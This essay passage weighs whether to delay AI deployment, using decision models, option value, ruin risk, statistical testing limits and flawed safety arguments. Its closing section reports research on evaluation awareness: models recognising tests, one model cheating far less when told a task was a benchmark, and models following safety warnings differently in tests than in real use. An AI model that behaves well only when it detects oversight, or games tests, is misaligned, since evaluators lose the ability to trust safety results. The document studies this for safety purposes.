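Yampolskiy's comparison with other products supports a more moderate rule. In AEI's account of American drug regulation, the developer must show that a treatment meets acceptable safety standards, and surveillance continues after approval because nobody can foresee every consequence. Drug makers therefore carry the burden of proof but do not have to guarantee safety in all circumstances. An AI developer could carry the same burden for a stated use if tests before release can produce enough evidence about the risks that matter.

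## Decision models of waiting under uncertainty

Nobody can reliably say how likely superintelligence is to cause a disaster. Some people see this as a reason to go ahead, because every frightening scenario is only a guess, while others see it as a reason to wait until somebody knows more. Economists and philosophers have modeled this choice, and they reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn and which mistakes people can undo.

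### Cowen, Alexander and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. People who saw the first printing presses had no real idea of the changes that would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

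In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander also looked for a better argument that Cowen might have meant. Perhaps Cowen was relying on a base rate, since about a hundred major inventions have appeared without killing humanity. But Alexander offered a rival base rate. About a dozen times, he wrote, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human ancestor, and each time the earlier species died out. Anyone who uses either figure has to explain why it is the relevant one.

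Cowen may have meant that extinction is only one of a great many possible outcomes. Alexander replied with the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Anyone can invent dozens of harmless explanations for the ship, but inventing more doesn't make it safer. Alexander also argued that Cowen can't treat a danger as having zero probability until somebody proves it. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, according to Alexander, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

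These replies rebut the claim that ignorance makes extinction unlikely, but they don't establish how likely it is. Alexander himself estimated the probability at 33 per cent, and added that someone totally uncertain about a statement should assign it 50 per cent. That rule has the same fault as Bognar's equal probabilities, and Alexander had just objected to counting outcomes this way.

Cowen's case for action doesn't depend only on his claim about probabilities, though, and Alexander says little about his other arguments. Cowen thinks the long period of American safety and slow technological change is ending regardless of what anyone does about AI, so a cautious country can't choose "ongoing stasis". He would rather face the upheaval with the benefits of AI than without them. He also thinks that AI could help with other existential risks, that a pause would let China take the lead, and that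 no international agreement is available.

This is a more serious argument, but it shows only that every path is uncertain. Some paths could still be much more dangerous than others, and a country could accept rapid change from medical AI while postponing superintelligence. Cowen's expectations about China and American power are also forecasts, which a consistent agnostic would hold tentatively. A commenter on the forum post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that people can know a technology's immediate effects well without knowing its distant ones. Engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century.

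Alexander's 33 per cent isn't enough to decide what to do either, because a probability supports a decision only when combined with some account of what would be lost under each option and what people would know later. There is a strong case for waiting if ten years of research would bring the risk down to 3 per cent, but if waiting would leave it at 33 per cent forever, the only choice is whether to accept it.

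### Ruin and repeated exposure

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that people should hold back when there is a risk of ruin, even if the chance of harm is tiny. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses all his money and can no longer bet to win it back.

The arithmetic is simple. If each exposure carries an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore:

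1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the total chance over 50 exposures is about 39 per cent. At one in ten thousand, the figure Taleb and colleagues use, the total passes one half after about 6,900 exposures. They argue that people tend to judge each risk as a one-off. The reasoning that makes a small risk of ruin seem reasonable today will make another seem reasonable tomorrow, and anyone who keeps accepting such risks is eventually almost certain to be ruined.

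Small monthly risks add up quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1 per cent a month. A company that stayed at that cap for 30 months would have a 26 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With three such companies over 50 months, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe is 78 per cent, if their risks are independent.

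Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. They would require those who propose an activity that risks ruin to show its safety with "scientific near-certainty". This standard is among the strictest, but they apply it only where the harm could be both irreversible and systemic, meaning that it could spread through the whole world. For local or recoverable harms they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and well understood, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops. Their standard would apply to an AI system that could permanently end human control, provided the possibility is genuine, but not to a faulty sepsis model.

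The infinite cost has the same problem as Yampolskiy's infinite value of the universe. But the repeated-exposure argument also works with a finite loss, as long as that loss is too great to accept at the total probability across all exposures, whatever the probability of each one.

The argument assumes that p stays the same because nobody learns anything between exposures. Suppose the chance starts at 1 per cent and engineers reduce it by a tenth after every exposure. The total chance over 50 exposures is about 9.5 per cent, and it stays below 10 per cent however long they continue. Wildavsky's case for trial and error depends on such improvement. But people learn only from failures they survive, so smaller accidents would have to give some warning of the risk. Each new frontier model is also more capable than the last, so p could rise even as safety methods improve.

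### Option value

Waiting may be worth something even to someone who is not averse to risk, if people can learn more in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this argument about irreversible decisions in 1974. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, called option value, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

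Suppose a company has a model that would yield a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is unsafe, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95, so release is worth it on average.

The company could also wait for one period, perhaps a year. Waiting cuts the benefit to 9, because people go without the model in the meantime, but with probability q the company finds out whether the model is safe. If it finds out, it releases a safe model and scraps an unsafe one, which is worth 0.995 × 9 = 8.955 on average. If it learns nothing, it releases the model anyway, and the expected value is 8.955 − 5 = 3.955. The value of waiting is therefore:

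8.955q + 3.955(1 − q) = 3.955 + 5q

This exceeds 4.95 only if q is above about 0.20, so the company should wait if it has better than about a one in five chance of learning what it needs to know during the year.

Two people could agree on every number except q and still reach opposite decisions. Someone who thinks a year of testing has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a fatal flaw will want to wait, and someone who thinks it has a 5 per cent chance will want to release. The required q also depends on how likely the model is to be unsafe:

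| Chance that the model is unsafe | Expected value of release now | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.90 | Never, even if the company is certain to learn the truth |
| 0.2% | 7.98 | If q is above about 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | If q is above about 0.20 |
| 1% | −0.10 | If there is any chance of learning the truth |

The 0.01 per cent in the top row is Ball's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. If the loss is 1,000, nobody who accepts that estimate would choose to delay release. But extinction is arguably far worse than a hundred times the benefit of one model. If the loss were 1,000,000, release would have a negative expected value even with a 0.01 per cent chance of takeover, and any chance of learning the truth would justify waiting.

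If premise 3 holds without exception in this example, so that evidence of safety comes only from use, q is zero for as long as the company holds the model back. Delay then only wastes time, and the choice is between releasing now and never releasing. The company should release if the risk is 0.5 per cent, but should never release if it is 1 per cent, because nothing will change while it waits. Critics who say that testing can reveal nothing are therefore arguing against delay, but if the risk is high enough they are also arguing for a permanent ban.

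A company may have options between full release and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, shows that greater uncertainty raises the value of postponing an irreversible rollout, but also the value of a small pilot with bounded losses. In both cases the firm can proceed if the news is good and stop if it is bad. A firm that commits fully at once must accept the outcome either way, so greater uncertainty gives it no such benefit. Whether an AI pilot has bounded losses depends on the danger. A hospital can limit a trial of a sepsis model to one ward, but there may be no comparable way to limit a trial of a system that could escape its developers' control.

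"Waiting" can also mean different things in different debates. In climate policy it usually means postponing cuts in emissions, and the postponement itself does the irreversible damage. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) illustrates how waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour acting early. Delaying the release of AI also does irreversible harm, to patients who die before it arrives, but it preserves society's ability to decide again.

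A technology is easiest to steer early on, when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, businesses and habits have grown up around it and changing course is difficult. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. In the example, q may be low while little is lost by waiting and high only after the release has become hard to reverse.

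### Learning in the laboratory or from use

Two economic models of AI adoption lead to opposite recommendations, largely because they rest on different assumptions about q. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that pupils learn less with them.

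In this model, society starts with an estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever come, and lowers it with every year that passes without one. Suppose the initial estimate is 10 per cent and, if a disaster is coming, it has about a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. The estimate falls to about 4 per cent after ten years without a disaster, and to about 1.5 per cent after twenty. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are confident that no disaster is coming.

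If a technology improves faster, that can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so a technology that improves faster would do more harm in a disaster. Delay also matters less, because more of the total benefit comes in the distant future. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year and the technology's output grows at 2 per cent, all its future output is worth about 33 times this year's. If output grows at 4 per cent, the multiple is 100, so a lost year is a much smaller share of the total.

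The result assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. If AI improves partly because customers use it and pay for it, delay does more harm than the model allows. The most important assumption is that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, however few sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose this assumption for simplicity, but they think it isn't unreasonable, because people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

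The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning from use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) sets out a model with two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that a regulator discovers this in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which AI has been adopted. The regulator therefore learns nothing without adoption and is certain to detect any harm with full adoption.

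Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful, and values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Over one period, adoption isn't worth it, because the expected result is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But if the regulator can reverse adoption, full use in the first period will reveal whether AI is harmful. The 70 per cent chance of a second period with the full benefit and no damage is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today. The total is 0.43, so the regulator should allow AI everywhere at once, partly as an experiment.

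If adoption is irreversible, the regulator cannot act on bad news. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the best choice is then not to adopt AI at all. At 20 per cent, it is to begin with about 69 per cent of the possible uses and adopt the rest only if no harm appears. (These figures are calculated from Gans's payoffs because some formulas in his January 2024 draft contain algebraic errors.) So irreversibility favours a slower start even when the regulator can learn from use.

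A sepsis tool sold by the software company Epic caused a real harm that fits Gans's assumptions, because use exposed the tool's flaw and a hospital can switch it off. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the case. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing the tool had information it wouldn't have when it was needed.

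However, someone could have noticed the antibiotics problem without using the tool on patients, by checking when each input becomes available. Most real cases fall somewhere between learning only in the lab and learning only from use. Tests before release will reveal more about some risks than others, and a single adoption speed for all AI makes little sense under either model.

Neither model focuses on extinction. Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyber attacks, and says that worries about catastrophe mostly concern a more general kind of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman note that subtracting damage from consumption, as their model does, may not suit existential risk. Tegmark's objection to trial and error also applies to learning from use, since extinction would leave no second period.

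Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm they cause. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. Where governments cannot tax each sector differently, they can still help by forbidding use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. This conditional prohibition on deployment ends in their model because the necessary evidence arrives simply with the passage of time.

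### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), summarises the model as a planner deciding how long to run an AI that carries the same risk of extinction every year. The planner's best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

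A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose life at today's income is worth 6 units and extinction is worth 0. Under a logarithmic utility curve, a common assumption, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Multiplying income by ten then adds 2.3 units, and people break even at a 28 per cent risk of extinction, because a 72 per cent chance of 8.3 units is worth about 6. Multiplying income by a hundred raises the break-even risk to 43 per cent.

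Now suppose that extra income loses its value faster, so that no amount of money can add more than 1 unit. Multiplying income by ten adds 0.9 units and justifies a risk of 13 per cent. Even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of no more than about 14 per cent. People who disagree about how fast extra income loses its value will therefore disagree about how much risk to accept from AI, even if they share the same forecasts, and safety tests cannot settle that disagreement.

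Longer life has a different effect, because the extra years are as valuable as the first ones. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan at today's income, life would be worth 12 units and the break-even risk would be 50 per cent on either curve. Bostrom reports that adding lower mortality to Jones's model also greatly increases the acceptable risk.

Bostrom's own paper is mainly about lower mortality. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest calculation, people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below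 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit results almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If people gained only twenty years, for a total of 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent. The calculation also compares only launching immediately with never launching, so Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research reduces the risk over time.

Roughly, people should keep waiting while another year of research reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the harm done by the delay. The main harm is that about 2.5 per cent of people die each year and miss a launch that might have gone well. Suppose the initial risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If research removes only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, this rule favours launching at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it removes 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years,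 by which time the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. If it removes half each year, the best delay is about four years, and the risk falls to 3 per cent. Bostrom also finds in his fuller models that both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch.

He then drops the assumption that safety research always progresses at the same rate. Researchers have to work with weaker systems until one capable of superintelligence exists. They can then study it directly, so he expects a "safety windfall" of weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by slower gains. For many parameter values, this makes the best strategy one he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, often for a few months or a few years.

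Bostrom agrees with Ball that researchers learn most from the actual system, but he treats that as a reason to pause once they have it. This supports requiring that AI be shown safe before deployment rather than before development. His advice depends on researchers being able to study the system safely during the pause, which campaigners for the earlier requirement doubt.

In another version of the model, the developer doesn't know how risky the system is and runs tests on it. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass barely distinguishes them, but a system with a 95 per cent risk would usually fail. Even such crude tests improve the result, because the developer can launch early after repeated passes and keep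 working after failures. According to Bostrom, the tests are valuable only if the developer is willing to act on a failure.

All these results rest on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. That is why the annual death rate matters so much. Someone who also counts future generations would see extinction as a far greater loss and a delay of several decades as a small one. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this impersonal view even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors.

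Critics worry that readers will ignore that qualification. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. A participant in a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls it a technically correct calculation that assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply there defends the narrow scope as one component of a more complicated ethical view. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the narrow scope also means that nobody should quote the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable level of risk.

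*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, found to its author's surprise that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble from humanity's point of view. It also concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Someone who accepts Bostrom's person-affecting figures might therefore go ahead when someone considering all future generations would stop, even if they agreed on every fact.

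Bostrom adds that governments could implement a pause badly. It might come too early and discredit later calls for one, or exempt military projects and push research into secrecy. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while large training runs were stopped, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the runs resumed. A short moratorium might also become a permanent ban. These are predictions about politics that he doesn't test in his mathematical models, but any of them could cancel the benefit of a well-timed delay.

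The models so far have assumed a rate at which safety research reduces risk. Gan, the economist who described the proposed monthly cap, treats that rate as the central unknown. In his model, a regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year, for fear that a rival will overtake. The model covers the period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This takes 18 months at full speed, so the developer has 30 months with the permitted delay.

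Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the developer needs at least 17.2 months to reduce the danger by that factor, even with all its computing power devoted to safety. If the research is less than 0.57 times as productive, 30 months aren't enough, and the regulator cannot keep both promises.

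Gan proposes spending the early months entirely on safety and then developing the models along the original path. In his scenario, the available computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its capacity, instead of half, to match the original pace. It can use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which he shows that this policy works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

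This makes delay look well worth its drawbacks, but the 75 per cent and most of the other inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. The model establishes only that a strict limit on risk could require years of delay if safety research is weak, but little delay if it is productive. A regulator who sets both the limit and a deadline in advance is therefore guessing how productive safety research will be.

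### Choosing a policy when forecasts conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that depend less on any one forecast. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence, but admit they cannot be certain.

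They compare how policies perform if the expectations behind them turn out to be wrong. They argue that drastic controls designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI proves to be a normal technology, whose problems, such as inequality, resemble those of earlier technologies. They therefore recommend resilience, as Wildavsky usually did. Better defences against cyber attacks, for example, would be useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly. They also make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal in itself.

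A policy can be useful in every scenario and still be insufficient in the worst one. Defences that let society recover from serious accidents are little help against a loss from which it could never recover. Someone who thinks such a loss is plausible will want some measures aimed at it, even if they would be wasteful in a normal future. How much waste is reasonable depends on how likely the worst case is, so people who favour robust policies still have to make some judgement of that likelihood.

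*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published the following year, attacks the comparison with electricity. It grants that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but argues that this is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. A slow transformation could still be unlike any earlier one if machines eventually do most human thinking and physical work. The reply accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right anyway, and says that because AI is so unusual, countries must not slow down their own defensive capabilities. This gives some support to the claim that people with different forecasts can agree on what to do.

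The two sides also disagree about whether research could resolve the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. They say the risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on future events that nobody can observe in advance. The reply's author thinks AI is more like nuclear war.

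In option-value terms, this is another dispute about q. If misalignment is like the asteroid, research has a good chance of revealing the truth, which strengthens the case for waiting before an irreversible step. If it is more like nuclear war, a delay would reveal less, and the case for waiting has to depend on making systems safer in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "speculative" to argue against drastic measures, but their own definition of it makes a temporary delay look more worthwhile. The delay would still have to be worth what people give up for it, and people gave up almost nothing while the astronomers took their measurements.

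The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Bengio, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened, especially if capabilities advance suddenly. The 2025 edition mentions two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. Under one, new evidence of a risk triggers safeguards agreed in advance. Under the other, developers must provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. The trigger works only if warning signs appear early enough to act on, and the release requirement works only if tests can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones before the public uses them.

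## What testing and proof can establish before release

How much a developer can learn from tests before release depends first of all on how rare the failure is. Suppose a hospital tries a diagnostic model on n past cases and the model makes no fatal mistake. If the true chance of a fatal mistake is p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

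(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, the one-in-a-million claim needs about 4.7 million trials in total. The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would complete the trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. It is not the chance that a particular system is safe, which also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

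Premise 3, that evidence of safety comes only from use, is false for common failures, because a company can run 3,000 realistic trials before release. The premise is more plausible for rarer failures.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles when the paper was published.

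That calculation assumes that the cars kill no one. If they kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure the rate to within 20 per cent. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

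Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show, before driverless cars are sold, that they are safe enough with respect to deaths. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from RAND, which also published their study, adds that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars are on the road. Critics of the AI standard make a similar argument. But Kalra and Paddock want developers to find other ways of demonstrating safety, and they want regulators to write rules that change as the evidence comes in, rather than stop asking for evidence.

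### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced a harder version of the problem when they began to use computers to control aircraft and reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear in tests of one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

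In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini expressed this limit another way. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours. A year without an accident is therefore good evidence that the next week will be safe, but not that the next century will be.

Testing also lets programmers fix the bugs they find, but Butler and Finelli show that this doesn't help enough. In one experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program. After the first fix it still failed on 98 per cent of inputs, and after the sixth it failed on less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Wildavsky's trial and error likewise removes common faults quickly but leaves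 rare ones in place for a very long time.

Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

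Engineers also cannot confirm by testing that two versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours. A team could run the system for a hundred years and probably see no joint failure. If it then assumed independence, its estimate of the risk would be about a thousand times too low. An AI company makes a similar assumption if it multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards together, for example when one model monitors another that was trained on much the same data.

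Butler and Finelli see two alternatives and dislike both. Engineers can lower the reliability they demand of software to a level that tests can confirm, or they can "give up the notion of experimental quantification" and rely on reasoning about how they designed the program. For AI, the first option could mean restricting what a model can access, so that a failure does less damage and the company needs less confidence that none will occur.

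The difficulty has exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli identify another exception. A flight controller takes in about ten readings a second, and the expected time to test it is over a million years. If a program received only one input a day, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would be 1.3 years.

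Chatbots partly fit this exception, because a company can run millions of test conversations at once. The number of trials is a much smaller obstacle than it is for cars, provided that somebody can judge all the answers. But the disaster that worries Tegmark would probably take more than one bad answer. If a regulator allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that a model escapes human control at some point in its working life, each trial is a whole working life. By the rule of three, testers would need to observe 30,000 of them without an escape.

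### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Where developers cannot run enough trials, they have to argue from theory, from weaker systems or from tests of separate parts. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any such argument may be mistaken, and that for very small risks this possibility matters more than the risk the argument describes. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

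P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

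One in 1,000 is arguably a low estimate of the chance that an argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all medical journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers. They also mention a particle collider that ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. The flaw can be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

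Critics of precaution might reply that this reasoning would count against any action, even dropping a pencil, since any argument that an action is safe could be mistaken. Ord and colleagues answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it. Another objection is that uncertainty could just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated. That is true of a stated risk of 50 per cent, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, correcting almost any error would raise it.

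A second argument can reduce the risk given by the formula. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. As with the voting programs, this improvement depends on independence. Two arguments that both rely on a model's good behaviour in tests could fail for the same reason.

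A limit of one in 10,000 is less demanding for a developer, but still difficult to meet. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the company's safety argument is flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it is, the risk is at least five in 10,000, even if the argument implies no risk. To meet the limit, the company would need to reduce the chance of a flaw to 1 per cent or find other grounds for thinking that a flaw would be harmless. Nobody has a good way to measure either number for a frontier model, but both are far larger than the billionths that software engineers could not establish. The formula therefore rules out certainty and makes extremely low stated risks hard to believe, but more modest claims can still be credible.

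### Why AI models are harder to test

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of later use. This assumption failed for Epic's sepsis tool, which did well in internal tests and badly in hospitals. It fails completely when someone is trying to cause harm. A trick for getting round a model's safeguards may appear in only one random prompt in a million, but it will work every time for a person who has found it.

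The trials also need to be independent. A developer may learn little more from three million variations on the same question than from a few dozen. A developer that changes the model also can't be sure that the earlier results still apply.

A problem that car makers don't have is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of them. Only the remaining tests reveal anything about its ordinary behaviour, so the limit on its failure rate becomes:

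p ≈ 3/((1 − r)n)

If the model recognises 80 per cent of tests, the developer needs 15 million clean trials to support a failure rate of one in a million, five times as many as if the model recognised none. If the model recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. The 15 million figure is optimistic because it assumes that recognition is random. The scenarios most likely to make a model misbehave may also be the ones that look most like tests.

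Models often recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models and found that the classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well in all six. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

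How much this changes behaviour is less clear. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, an automated judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 per cent. But cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report whether the choices became better or worse, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results.

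A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice presents the findings as tentative.

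In a larger study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite effect. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Statements that they were in a test appeared in the models' reasoning in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, but also in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

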